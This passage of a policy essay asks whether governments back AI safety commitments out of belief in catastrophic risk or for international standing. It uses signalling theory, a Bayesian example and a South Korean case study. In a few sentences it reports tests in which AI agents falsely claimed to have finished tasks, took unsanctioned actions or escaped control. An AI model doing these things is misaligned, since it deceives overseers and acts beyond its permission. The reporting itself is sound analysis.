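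| Standing | When respected states are watching and few others have acted | Loss of the audience, or too many rivals |
| Imitation | After the states it regards as models have acted | A change of course by those states |
| Pressure from an ally | When the ally asks, or offers something in return | The ally's loss of interest, or its objections |

Most governments probably have some mixture of these motives. Different people in the same government can also hold different ones, as when a science minister fears the technology and a foreign minister wants a summit.

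In *World Society and the Nation-State*, the classic account of imitation, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) imagine discovering an unknown island society. They argue that, whatever its history, it would soon acquire a constitution, a census, the usual ministries and a policy for economic development. International organisations and professional advisers promote ready-made models of what a modern state should have, and officials are mostly "enactors of scripts". The evidence is that countries are similar where local conditions would predict differences. For example, women's university enrolment rose rapidly in rich and poor countries at about the same time. Many countries also divided schooling into stages of six, three and three years, a scheme that UNESCO statisticians had chosen in the 1950s to make enrolment figures comparable.

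AI safety institutes could spread in the same way. A government can announce one, as Yoon did in Seoul, without having any view on loss of control or hoping to rise in rank. It may simply think advanced countries have these institutes.

Imitation often leads to decoupling, in which a state formally adopts a policy or institution but does not change its practice. Meyer and colleagues observe that creating a ministry of education is easier than building schools. A decoupled safety institute would have a director, a website and a place in the international network, but it would test few models and affect no decisions.

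Decoupling does not prove that a government was insincere. It may have meant to test models but lacked the engineers, the computing power or the developers' permission. Copying can also be a sensible way to form a belief. A small government with no experts of its own might reasonably conclude from British alarm that the danger is real.

### Simmons's three kinds of ratifier

Human rights scholars have faced a similar puzzle for decades, because governments that torture prisoners also join treaties against torture. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) divides governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value the content of a treaty and expect to comply with it. Strategic ratifiers join because others are joining, or to avoid criticism, gain diplomatic rewards or please some group at home. They gamble that nobody will hold them to the treaty. False negatives share the treaty's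 values but do not ratify it.

The United States is Simmons's most prominent false negative. It protected the rights of women and children reasonably well in its own law, but when she wrote it had ratified neither the UN convention on women's rights nor the one on children's rights. Simmons identifies three obstacles that can stop a sympathetic government from ratifying. The legislature may refuse, especially where ratification requires a supermajority. States or provinces may fear losing powers to the centre. In common-law countries, judges may apply the treaty in ways that the government cannot predict. By the mid-1990s only five countries had not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Two of them, the United States and Switzerland, were Western industrialised countries with highly federal systems.

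AI summit declarations need no ratification, so these obstacles mostly disappear. A government that believes in the danger might still refuse to sign because an ally or its own industry ministry objects, or because it dislikes another clause. Refusal is also evidence about belief only if the declaration mentions the danger, so Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is not a false negative on catastrophic risk.

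Simmons argues that most governments ratify treaties because they support them. This may not apply to AI declarations, because treaties are more burdensome to join. One of her arguments is that if ratification imposed no burden, every government would have ratified immediately, but the main treaty on civil and political rights took ten years to reach the 35 ratifications it needed. By contrast, the Bletchley Declaration had almost all its signatories by the end of the summit, roughly as one would expect if signing imposed no burden.

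She also expects more strategic commitments when outsiders have little information about what governments do. In her data, governments copied their neighbours most in regions where information was scarce. Outsiders know little about what most AI safety institutes do, so conditions favour strategic commitment.

China's record shows that whether a government signs a declaration can be weak evidence of what it believes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China signed at Bletchley and in Paris but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. China was excluded from the leaders' session in Seoul, which is a much simpler explanation than Beijing changing its view of catastrophic risk twice in fifteen months.

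If signing a treaty raised a state's standing, other governments ought to notice when it signed. Nielsen and Simmons looked for both material rewards and praise in *Rewards for Ratification*, and Simmons (2012) describes the results in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*. Ratifying the treaties on civil rights and torture brought virtually no increase in aid, trade or investment. German and Norwegian officials confirmed that ratification was not even an informal condition for aid. The US State Department completely ignored ratification in its 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008. In 34,335 EU briefings, the researchers found only very weak signs of recognition, and for only one treaty.

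These findings make it less plausible that a government signs a declaration for standing when it is one of many guests. They apply less to hosting, which has rewards other than praise. A government may still sign hoping for admiration it never receives, as Mercer's theory of prestige would predict.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Because anyone can claim a motive, scholars look for costly signals, which are acts that an actor without that motive would find too burdensome. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a later penalty for breaking their word, such as punishment by voters. They sink costs when they spend money at the start that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops.

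CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI policy in October 2023. Its examples of tying hands include public policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. In a middle power, a prime minister could tie her hands by telling parliament that no ministry will buy a model until the national institute has tested it. She could sink costs by buying computers and hiring engineers for the tests.

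A sacrifice shows belief only if a government that wanted just standing would not make it. Let *c* be what a government gives up by acting, *s* the value of the standing it earns, and *b* the extra value that a believer sees in making a catastrophe less likely. A government that wants only standing will act if *s* is greater than *c*, while a believer that also enjoys the standing will act if *s* + *b* is greater than *c*. The act therefore separates the two only when *c* lies between *s* and *s* + *b*. Both will act if *c* is below that range, and neither will if it is above. For a middle power this range may be narrow, because *b* is small when one country's efforts barely change what developers in California do.

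Tying hands also requires someone who will punish a broken promise. Simmons surveyed people at universities and academic conferences in the United States and Colombia. She asked whether their country should follow rules against the psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. A random half also read that such abuse violated a convention their country had ratified. This raised the share answering "yes" from 56 to 67 per cent among the Americans and from 37 to 50 per cent among the Colombians. But the respondents were well informed, and the treaty was binding. A non-binding declaration on AI that few voters have heard of would presumably tie a government's hands much less.

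Conditional promises are also poor evidence of belief. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment recommended "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises certain safeguards if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. One attraction is that people can adopt them without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. But sceptics who think the condition will never arise expect never to have to apply the safeguards, so the promise is less of a burden to them than to believers.

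Quek (2020) adds two more kinds of cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not anyone tests the promise, like the yearly bill for a foreign military base. A state pays reducible costs at the start but can offset them later by keeping its word. The costs of an AI safety institute are mostly sunk costs when the government sets it up and installment costs in every later budget.

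Quek also tested in experiments how credible people found each kind of signal. For three of the four, including both of Fearon's, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one. Only high-cost signals were more credible. The experiments measured observers' judgments, which may be wrong. Still, they suggest that a token institute with a handful of staff will impress few people abroad.

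Most real acts fit more than one category, which can make bluffing easier. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money but also raises a state's chance of winning a war, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Similarly, an AI safety institute gives a government engineers, industry contacts and technical advice, all useful for economic policy, so a government with no fear of catastrophe might still pay for one.

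### Five tests of motive

An observer should ask who bears the burden of a government's AI safety policy and who is watching. Calling for limits on other countries' developers requires little sacrifice. A government gives up more if it burdens its own companies, offends an ally, or pays for testing that no foreign minister will ever hear about. But governments also spend heavily on prestige, as the United States did in the space race, so high spending alone does not show belief. Spending should also be judged against a country's wealth, since an institute that Britain can easily afford would be a serious commitment for Kenya.

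A second test compares what a government tells foreigners with what it tells people at home. A government that believes its warnings should repeat them in speeches to parliament, instructions to regulators and plans for emergencies. If they appear only in texts for foreigners, standing is the likelier motive. But the messages can also differ because diplomats and domestic officials use different vocabularies, or because a minister keeps quiet at home to avoid frightening people. Consistency can mislead too, because governments also make status claims to impress their own voters, as Beaumont argues. A prime minister who warns voters about rogue AI may mainly be promoting his summit, so his funding requests to parliament are better evidence of belief than his speeches there.

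One test is whether a government keeps warning of catastrophe after such warnings go out of fashion. They probably earned governments less standing once the Trump administration had made its dislike of them clear in early 2025. Governments that had issued them for standing then had a reason to stop, while believers had no new reason to think the danger was smaller. Yet an institute with permanent staff may continue after everyone has lost interest in it, and a believer may drop the word "catastrophic" to keep an ally in the talks while it continues to test models. A government may also persist because it can stand out more easily once its rivals have left. The test works poorly when new evidence brings the subject back into favour. After AI agents took unsanctioned action in the tests made public in July 2026, both kinds of government had a reason to speak.

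If a policy survives a change of government, it did not depend entirely on one leader's fears or vanity. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026). That is evidence about the new administration, but it hardly shows that the institute's founders were insincere. Survival is also ambiguous, because a wish for standing can pass from one party to another, as South Korea's did from Yoon to Lee Jae-myung.

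*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) mentions the familiar explanation that governments unsure of their political future join treaties to "lock in" the policies they prefer. A government that wanted only approval would have less reason to bind its successors. However, Simmons found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to ratify treaties near the end of their time in power, which fits a wish for short-term political gain. A leader who is about to leave can make promises more easily because someone else will have to keep them.

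Private statements come closest to direct evidence of belief. Internal briefings are most useful if officials wrote them before their government had decided to host or sign anything, because the writers then had no foreign audience to impress and no decision to justify. But private statements have audiences too. An official may exaggerate the danger of AI to get money from the finance ministry, or play it down to reassure an American colleague. People who leak documents usually have their own aims, and former ministers talking to historians often make their motives sound better than they were.

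### A worked example with invented numbers

An observer can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, to work out how far a piece of evidence should change their mind. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the government believes in the risk than if it wants standing. All the probabilities below are invented.

Suppose that an observer thinks it equally likely that a government acts from belief or for standing. The government then has a chance to sign a free declaration. A believer would sign it with probability 0.9 and a government seeking standing with probability 0.8. If it signs, the probability of belief becomes

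(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The signature raises the observer's estimate that the government is a believer from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose the statement is harder to sign, perhaps because it commits the government to rules that its own companies oppose. A believer would sign it with probability 0.6 and a government seeking standing with probability 0.15. The same calculation then gives 0.30 / 0.375, or 80 per cent.

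| What the government does | Probability under belief | Probability under standing | Probability of belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the free declaration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Declines the free declaration | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Signs the costly statement | 0.6 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Declines the costly statement | 0.4 | 0.85 | 32% |

When a government declines the free declaration, the observer's estimate changes almost as much as when it declines the costly one, because refusals are rare and, on these numbers, twice as common among governments that want standing. But this result depends on two small probabilities that are easy to get wrong. If believers declined free declarations as often as governments that want standing, the observer would learn nothing from a refusal.

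Declining the costly statement lowers the probability of belief only to 32 per cent, because four believers in ten decline in this example. These are Simmons's false negatives. An observer who assumed that every believer signs would wrongly conclude that none of the states that declined were believers. In theory, holding back can also signal greater resolve. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes this result for states that can commit in advance to how they will use a costly act, when others already think they are likely to be highly resolved.

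About twelve free signatures would change the observer's view as much as one costly signature, but only if each were independent of the others. They rarely are, because a foreign ministry that signed one declaration will often sign the next out of habit. The five tests also overlap. A well-funded institute may score well on cost, persistence and survival, but these scores are not three separate pieces of evidence.

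The observer's starting estimate also matters. One who began at 20 per cent would reach 50 per cent after the costly signature, while one who began at 80 per cent would reach 94 per cent, even if both gave the signature the same weight as evidence.

### When both motives are present, or the costly statement brings standing

So far the example has allowed only one motive at a time. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 25 per cent to belief alone, 25 per cent to both motives and 50 per cent to standing alone. The total for belief is still 50 per cent, but the total for standing is now 75 per cent. Suppose also that any believer has a 60 per cent chance of signing the costly statement, whether or not it also wants standing.

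After a signature, the three probabilities become 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The total for belief rises to 80 per cent, as in the earlier version, but the total for standing falls only from 75 to 60 per cent, rather than from 50 to 20. Strong evidence that a government believes in the risk is therefore only weak evidence that it does not also want standing.

For a government with both motives, it is more useful to ask whether it would have signed without the belief. Suppose that 60 of 100 such governments sign the costly statement and 90 sign the free declaration, and that belief never deters a government that would sign for standing alone. If 15 of the 60 would have signed the costly statement anyway, belief made the difference for the other 45, or three quarters. If 80 of the 90 would have signed the free declaration anyway, belief made the difference for only 10, or one in nine.

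Signing the statement that requires a sacrifice is weaker evidence of belief if it also brings standing. In the version with a single motive, if the prospect of praise raises a standing-seeker's probability of signing from 0.15 to 0.45 while a believer's stays at 0.6, a signature raises the probability of belief only to 57 per cent, and a refusal lowers it to 42 per cent. If a standing-seeker were as likely to sign as a believer, signing would not change the probability of belief. If a standing-seeker were more likely to sign, say with probability 0.75, a signature would lower the probability of belief slightly, to 44 per cent. That could happen if the sponsors offered signatories seats on a prestigious panel and some believers refused to sign because they thought the text was badly drafted.

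The order in which governments sign may help to separate belief from the pursuit of standing, but only partly. Early signatories get most of the attention, so they include both believers and governments that want to stand out. Late signatories gain little distinction, but they may be copying the others rather than acting on belief.

Nobody seems to have estimated these probabilities for real statements on AI. An observer could start by identifying the governments that could gain the most standing from a particular statement and had the weakest record of concern about severe risk, then counting how many signed it.

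## Did South Korea's later conduct match the language of Seoul?

South Korea endorsed two statements on AI in May 2024. The leaders' declaration, which President Yoon adopted, did not describe any catastrophe, while the ministers' statement a day later warned of biological weapons and of models that escape human oversight. South Korea's conduct since then fits the leaders' declaration well. It has also acted on the ministers' warnings, but it has spent little money and imposed almost no binding requirements.

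### An institute with six evaluators

On 27 November 2024, Yoon's government opened the AI safety institute he had announced at the summit. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) describes it as a follow-up to the summit. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body.

The institute had several purposes from the start, so a government could have wanted it out of fear of AI, for international standing or to help its exporters. When Yoon announced it, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* gave its aims as leading the global AI race and limiting the harm AI might do. The founding plan's vision, which the same newspaper reported in *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, was "a global AI safety hub representing the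 Asia-Pacific region", and one of the plan's three goals was to help South Korean companies make their products safe. At the opening, the director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said the institute was not a regulator and would not hinder companies expanding abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The institute opened with eight staff from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30. In September 2026 it had only six people doing technical evaluations, against 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명* (2026). Edaily also found that the institute had far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. A column in Mint, *AI oversight*, puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year. Britain's economy is roughly twice the size of South Korea's, so economic size explains only a small part of the gap in staff.

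The institute's six evaluators tested 42 South Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). But the institute published only the models' names and the test categories, with no scores. Its first detailed report, released in June 2026, covered tests it had run with Singapore's institute on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks. Agents that did the tasks well did not reliably protect the data, and some agents claimed to have finished work without running the required tools. The report did not name the models.

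This secrecy suggests that the government was not testing models mainly for show, since unpublished results bring little credit. ZDNet Korea reports that people in the industry had a less flattering explanation. They thought the institute did not want to reveal how South Korean models compared with American ones. Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the quality of the tests, so observers abroad would have struggled to tell a serious institute from a decoupled one.

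Some of the institute's work does concern severe risk. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (Jeong, 2026), an Electronic Times report on a visit to the institute, describes staff testing models for dangers to cybersecurity and national security, and for what agents might do on their own. Such testing requires developers' cooperation, which the institute has only partly secured. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 to share testing methods, and the science ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic that year.

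Five months later, Kim still listed pre-release access to models as an unsolved problem. In an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, he said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He had asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that a misbehaving agent could not reach other systems. He also stressed that the institute cannot approve or stop a release.

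Kim warned in the interview that the risks of AI were only beginning, and that agents could hurt people who had never used them. His examples were mostly everyday ones, such as deleted files, unwanted payments and cheating in the university entrance exam with AI glasses. He mentioned AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals only to explain why evaluators need different kinds of expertise. The institute's next public project is a website where citizens can report harm from AI. This is useful work, but it has more to do with consumer protection than with the ministers' warnings in Seoul.

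### A threshold that no model has crossed

The AI Basic Act failed to pass before the summit, but it passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for the most powerful models are the closest South Korea has come to acting on the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. They apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in California's law. According to ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"*, a company with such a model must manage the model's risks throughout its life and submit a safety report.

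In The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, officials describe these duties as the world's first legal safety obligations for frontier AI. This claim overlooks the European Union's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025.

When the Act came into force, the government said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, so the duties had no practical effect. Published estimates put several American models above 10²⁶ operations, but ZDNet Korea reported from a ministry briefing that the government would also consider a model's level of technology and other conditions. Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy, called the duties a precaution against much more powerful future systems. He added that over 80 per cent of the Act's articles promote the AI industry.

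The penalties are mild too. The government promised not to investigate or fine anyone for at least a year, and said it might extend this grace period. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,300, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations.

Passing the Act was weak evidence that the government believed in catastrophic risk. The Act imposed no immediate burden on any South Korean developer of large models, so a government that only wanted to look responsible could have passed it just as easily. The Act's compute threshold was also based on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than the capabilities that had worried ministers in Seoul. One industry source told ZDNet Korea that a large model is not necessarily dangerous.

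Some legislators want the law to do more. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what their agents may do. Bills are easy to introduce, and others in the group would have loosened the rules on labelling AI content. But the proposals from Kim Sung-won and Kim Hyun addressed a South Korean audience, and they show concern about dangerous models in both main parties.

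South Korean companies also made promises at the summit. Naver and Samsung were among sixteen developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a framework for handling severe risks. Naver's framework, published in June 2024, covers misuse and loss of control, the second of which it addressed more directly than Yoon had. Naver gave up little by publishing it, since no South Korean model was large enough to trigger even the later law. The framework is also evidence of Naver's views, which may differ from the government's.

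### Safety spending and AI spending

The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 shows its priorities most clearly. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (Park, 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party legislator, obtained from the ministry. The ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, including models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. The safety money also has to pay for work on deepfakes and ethics assessments, so the amount for severe risk must be smaller.

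The ratio exaggerates the neglect somewhat, because chips are much more expensive than researchers. One project to buy servers with graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without that project, the ministry would still spend 84 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety.

The trend is also mixed. The ministry classified no spending as safety and trust in 2023, and in 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The safety budget would grow by 36 per cent in 2027, which we would not expect from a government that had lost interest, but spending on performance and infrastructure would grow by 116 per cent.

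The government's total AI budget for 2026 is larger still, at 9.9 trillion won, three times the previous year's, according to National Assembly budget office figures reported by Kim Yong-hoon (2026) in *AI에 나랏돈 10조*. ZDNet Korea's *AI 예산 10조원 돌파했지만* (2026) puts the budget slightly higher and adds that Samsung and SK Hynix invest about 70 trillion won in plant and equipment.

The government also plans to spend 4.7 trillion won on a programme, starting in March 2027, to build a frontier model (The Korea Times, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026). This is about 170 times the ministry's safety budget for that year. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the programme would address problems humanity had been unable to solve and respond to cybersecurity threats. The government therefore treats dangerous AI as a reason to spend money, but mostly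 on building its own powerful AI.

### Two comparisons with nuclear weapons

South Korean officials have said much the same things about AI at home and abroad since Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025. His government's main strategy document for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, 2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It lists twelve strategic areas, including computing infrastructure, talent, regulatory innovation, defence and a "global AI initiative". None has safety in its name, although several could include safety measures.

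Lee's speeches to foreign audiences have also focused on growth and shared benefits. South Korea has therefore been largely consistent, but only because it has rarely warned of catastrophe anywhere.

Lee came closest to matching the language of Seoul on 24 September 2025, when he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI. TRT World reports that he recalled how the UN's founders had faced "the emerging threat of nuclear weapons", and said it was time to explore new ways of governing AI. He also repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that could grow up to devour us. This was much more alarming than Yoon's remarks in Seoul about deepfakes and the digital divide. However, Lee mainly called for the "responsible use" of AI, which is the language of responsible AI rather than frontier safety.

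Ten months later, Lee's science minister, Bae, made the same comparison. He told reporters in South Korea that governments were likely to tighten their control over frontier models. "They're almost like nuclear weapons," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026). Lee had used the comparison to argue for international governance, but Bae used it to argue for building a frontier model in South Korea before other countries stopped sharing theirs. He estimated that the hardware for one would cost about 3.5 trillion won.

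Bae's fear was practical, since the United States had placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chairman of the presidential council and a former head of Naver Cloud's AI centre, warned in August that such controls could return at any time. He said that unequal access to leading models could leave some countries less capable than others. The government is committing trillions of won to address this worry, so there is little reason to doubt its sincerity, but the worry is about having too little frontier AI.

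In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI development might need to slow down. The Electronic Times described South Korea's answer as "safe acceleration" (Jeong 2026, *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI*). On 1 October the presidential council held a seminar on the question, and inews24 summarized it in a headline as slowing down coming second. Kim Sung-hoon, head of the AI company Upstage, argued that South Korea should first develop self-improving AI and then consider slowing down along with everyone else. Ha said that the country needed safe frontier AI to join the top three.

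A South Korean government that believed in catastrophic risk could also have refused to slow down alone, because that would weaken its own companies and barely change what happens in California. But we would expect such a government to ask others to slow down together. The speakers favoured international cooperation on safety, but only after South Korea had secured its own technology and its own ability to evaluate models.

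### Convening under Lee Jae-myung

The institute opened six days before Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him eleven days later and passed the AI Basic Act while he was suspended from office. Lee, who won the election that followed, avoided the slogan "Global Pivotal State" and promised to put national interests over values. Chatham House nevertheless expected him to keep an outward-looking foreign policy and cited the summits his government hosts as part of it.

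| Date | Event | South Korea's role | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | UN Security Council debate on AI | Chair | Responsible use and security |
| October–November 2025 | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Gyeongju | Host | Supply chains, technology and growth |
| May 2026 | Announcement of the Global AI Hub | Founder and future host | AI for disease control, climate and shared benefits |
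| July 2026 | San Francisco AI Summit | Host | Chips, investment and "AI for All" |
| October 2026 | Global AI and Digital Summit, Seoul | Co-host with the World Bank | AI for developing countries |
| October 2026 | UN committee vote on military AI | Joint leader with the Netherlands | AI and international security |
| October 2026 | Preparations for the 2027 UN dialogue on AI governance | Co-chair | Cooperation on opportunities and challenges |

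South Korea received the first two roles by rotation, so holding them is little evidence of what Lee wanted, and how his government used them is better evidence. Draudt-Véjares (2025), in *South Korea's APEC Moment*, argues that Seoul used its year as APEC chair to establish itself as a maker of technology rules and to offer its AI law as a model for the region. She wrote before the summit ended, but the leaders did adopt an AI initiative. Lee had promised at the Security Council that the initiative would help AI contribute to the prosperity of humanity.

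The San Francisco summit was South Korea's own idea, and its language differs more from that of the 2024 ministers than anything else in the record. Lee delivered a "San Francisco AI Declaration" with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman on stage. According to The Korea Herald, he pledged to make South Korea "an indispensable core country in the global AI supply chain" and a test bed where companies could put AI to work faster than anywhere else. He also promised that AI would develop in a "responsible and human-centered way". The Herald's long account of the declaration mentions no severe risk, although that same month developers published their accounts of agents escaping control in tests.

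President Lee was speaking to investors. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, report that South Korea announced $950 billion in AI initiatives around the summit, including a $500 billion deal between Nvidia and SK Hynix. The president could have feared AI and still not raised loss of control with that audience. But he chose the occasion, and he had two of the most influential people in frontier AI beside him.

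The Global AI Hub is meant to make this convening role permanent. According to The Korea Times' *PM vows to make seamless preparations to launch Global AI Hub*, it would bring together the AI work of nine global organisations and five development banks on problems such as disease control and climate change. A sixth bank had joined by October 2026, when South Korea's science ministry and the World Bank hosted about 900 people from some 160 countries in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* reports that the finance minister promised to help build a world in which no country misses out on AI. He presented South Korea, which once received aid, as a partner for developing countries.

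So South Korea's convening continued, and even grew, while access and development became the main themes. The change is smaller than it looks, because the severe warnings of 2024 had probably come from Britain. Without Britain as co-chair, South Korea kept the two themes it had added, innovation and inclusivity. The division of labour was still visible in May 2026, when experts met in Seoul to discuss the new International AI Safety Report. The British embassy hosted the event, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). KDI, a South Korean state think tank, organised it with the British institute.

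Military AI is the main exception. South Korea, then under Yoon, and the Netherlands first led a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 and have renewed it each year since. On 30 October 2026, a committee of the General Assembly adopted the third version with the support of 171 states (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). This version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. South Korea has an obvious reason to care about military AI because it borders North Korea. The resolution also brings it distinction because the UN has no other on the subject. The resolution deals with how armed forces use AI, and only partly with the dangers of frontier models.

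South Korea's role in the UN dialogue fits Yoon's earlier call for a UN organisation on AI. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly named South Korea's ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, to co-chair preparations for the 2027 dialogue with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*. South Korea could use the powers of the chair to bring severe risk back onto the agenda. The dialogue is due to meet on 3 and 4 May 2027.

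### The case for sincere concern

The institute has survived a political crisis and a change of government, and it kept "safety" in its name after Britain and the United States dropped the word from their institutes' names. Its staff spent well over a year testing models without publishing detailed results, and they now test for some of the dangers that ministers described in Seoul. The law lets the government choose when to use its category for very powerful models. The safety budget is still growing, though none of this has brought South Korea much attention abroad.

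The best evidence that South Korea is concerned about severe harm is its preparation for cyberattacks. Bae's ministry plans to use existing South Korean models to build one that finds security weaknesses, and to apply it in the public sector before the end of 2026. According to Asia Today's *‘AI 기본법’부터 ‘예타 폐지’까지* (2026), the ministry will also set up an emergency team for attacks on private companies and a single system for managing software weaknesses and patches. The patch system is unlikely to bring South Korea diplomatic prestige. The government is preparing because it expects to be attacked, and a large enough attack could do mass harm.

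There is much less evidence that anyone in charge of a budget fears losing control of AI. Kim Myuhng-joo talks about supervising AI agents and keeping records of what they do, but he is still asking the government for a facility to test them safely. Lee's comparison of AI to a tiger cub is the most striking warning on record, but he made it in a speech to a foreign audience, at a meeting South Korea was chairing.

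### The case for standing

South Korean officials have repeatedly said they want the country to rank high in AI. Yoon's adviser spoke of joining an "AI G3", and Lee's plan aims at the top three. Asia Today reports that when the science ministry listed its achievements of the past year, it led with South Korea's third place in international AI rankings. The article does not mention the safety institute. Chanlett-Avery and Lee describe an ambition to move from frequent guest to permanent member of the G7. A country that actively convenes international meetings has a better claim to membership.

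South Korea's themes also changed with its audience. It endorsed severe warnings about AI when it co-chaired the Seoul summit with Britain and the Biden administration was taking such warnings seriously. It talked about supply chains to American executives and about inclusion to the World Bank's guests. In 2026 it apparently joined none of the calls to control frontier AI, but it signed an American-led pact on supply chains. A government motivated mainly by fear of AI would presumably have changed themes less often.

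But the desire for standing explains the meetings better than it explains the spending. South Korea would not spend trillions of won on chips and models for standing alone. It sells most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors depend on, and wants to sell much more. Bae told reporters in July 2026 that many countries wanted AI that did not depend on the United States or China. He proposed a coalition around "K-AI", according to Herald Business' *Deputy PM Bae calls for W3.5tr investment to develop frontier AI*. Such a coalition would both raise South Korea's standing and find customers for its companies.

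Industrial ambition has probably driven most of South Korea's AI policy since the Seoul summit, including its spending, its light regulation and its desire for a frontier model. Its wish for international standing explains why it keeps convening meetings on AI. Its concern about severe harm is real when it comes to cyberattacks, but has had little visible influence on the rest of its policy.

### Where the tests run out

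The change of government does not show whether South Korea backed AI safety out of belief or for international standing, because both the institute and the interest in hosting international meetings survived it. South Korea's persistence after Washington lost patience with warnings of catastrophe is little more informative, because its own leaders had given few such warnings in 2024 and so had few to abandon. Its language was consistently mild at home and abroad, but either motive could explain that.

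Cost is the most informative test. The budget makes it very unlikely that the officials who control it rank loss of control among their most urgent problems. They may still believe in the danger but think that 60 evaluators in South Korea would do no more than six to change what American developers build. Only private papers, such as the ministry's reasons for setting the safety budget at 27.4 billion won, could show whether officials dismiss the danger or doubt that more evaluators would reduce it.

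The government may face a harder test, because the first South Korean model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could be one it has paid for. Bae estimated that a model to rival Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, which is a cautious assumption, together they would perform 10¹⁹ a second and reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

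The programme is due to start in March 2027, and the grace period on fines could end as early as January 2027. The science ministry will then have to decide whether to apply the safety duties to its own flagship project, and whether to let the institute test the model before its release. Doing so would burden a South Korean developer and might delay a model the government badly wants, so it would be much better evidence that the government believes in the safety agenda than anything in the record so far. The ministry could also extend the grace period, or find that the model does not meet the law's other conditions.

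## Which states signed the 2026 calls to control frontier AI, and why?

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a one-page statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty countries and the European Commission backed it at launch. South Korea, Japan, India, France and Britain did not, and none of the five appears to have joined since. France launched its own call in November, and six days later the other four signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains.

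### The September call

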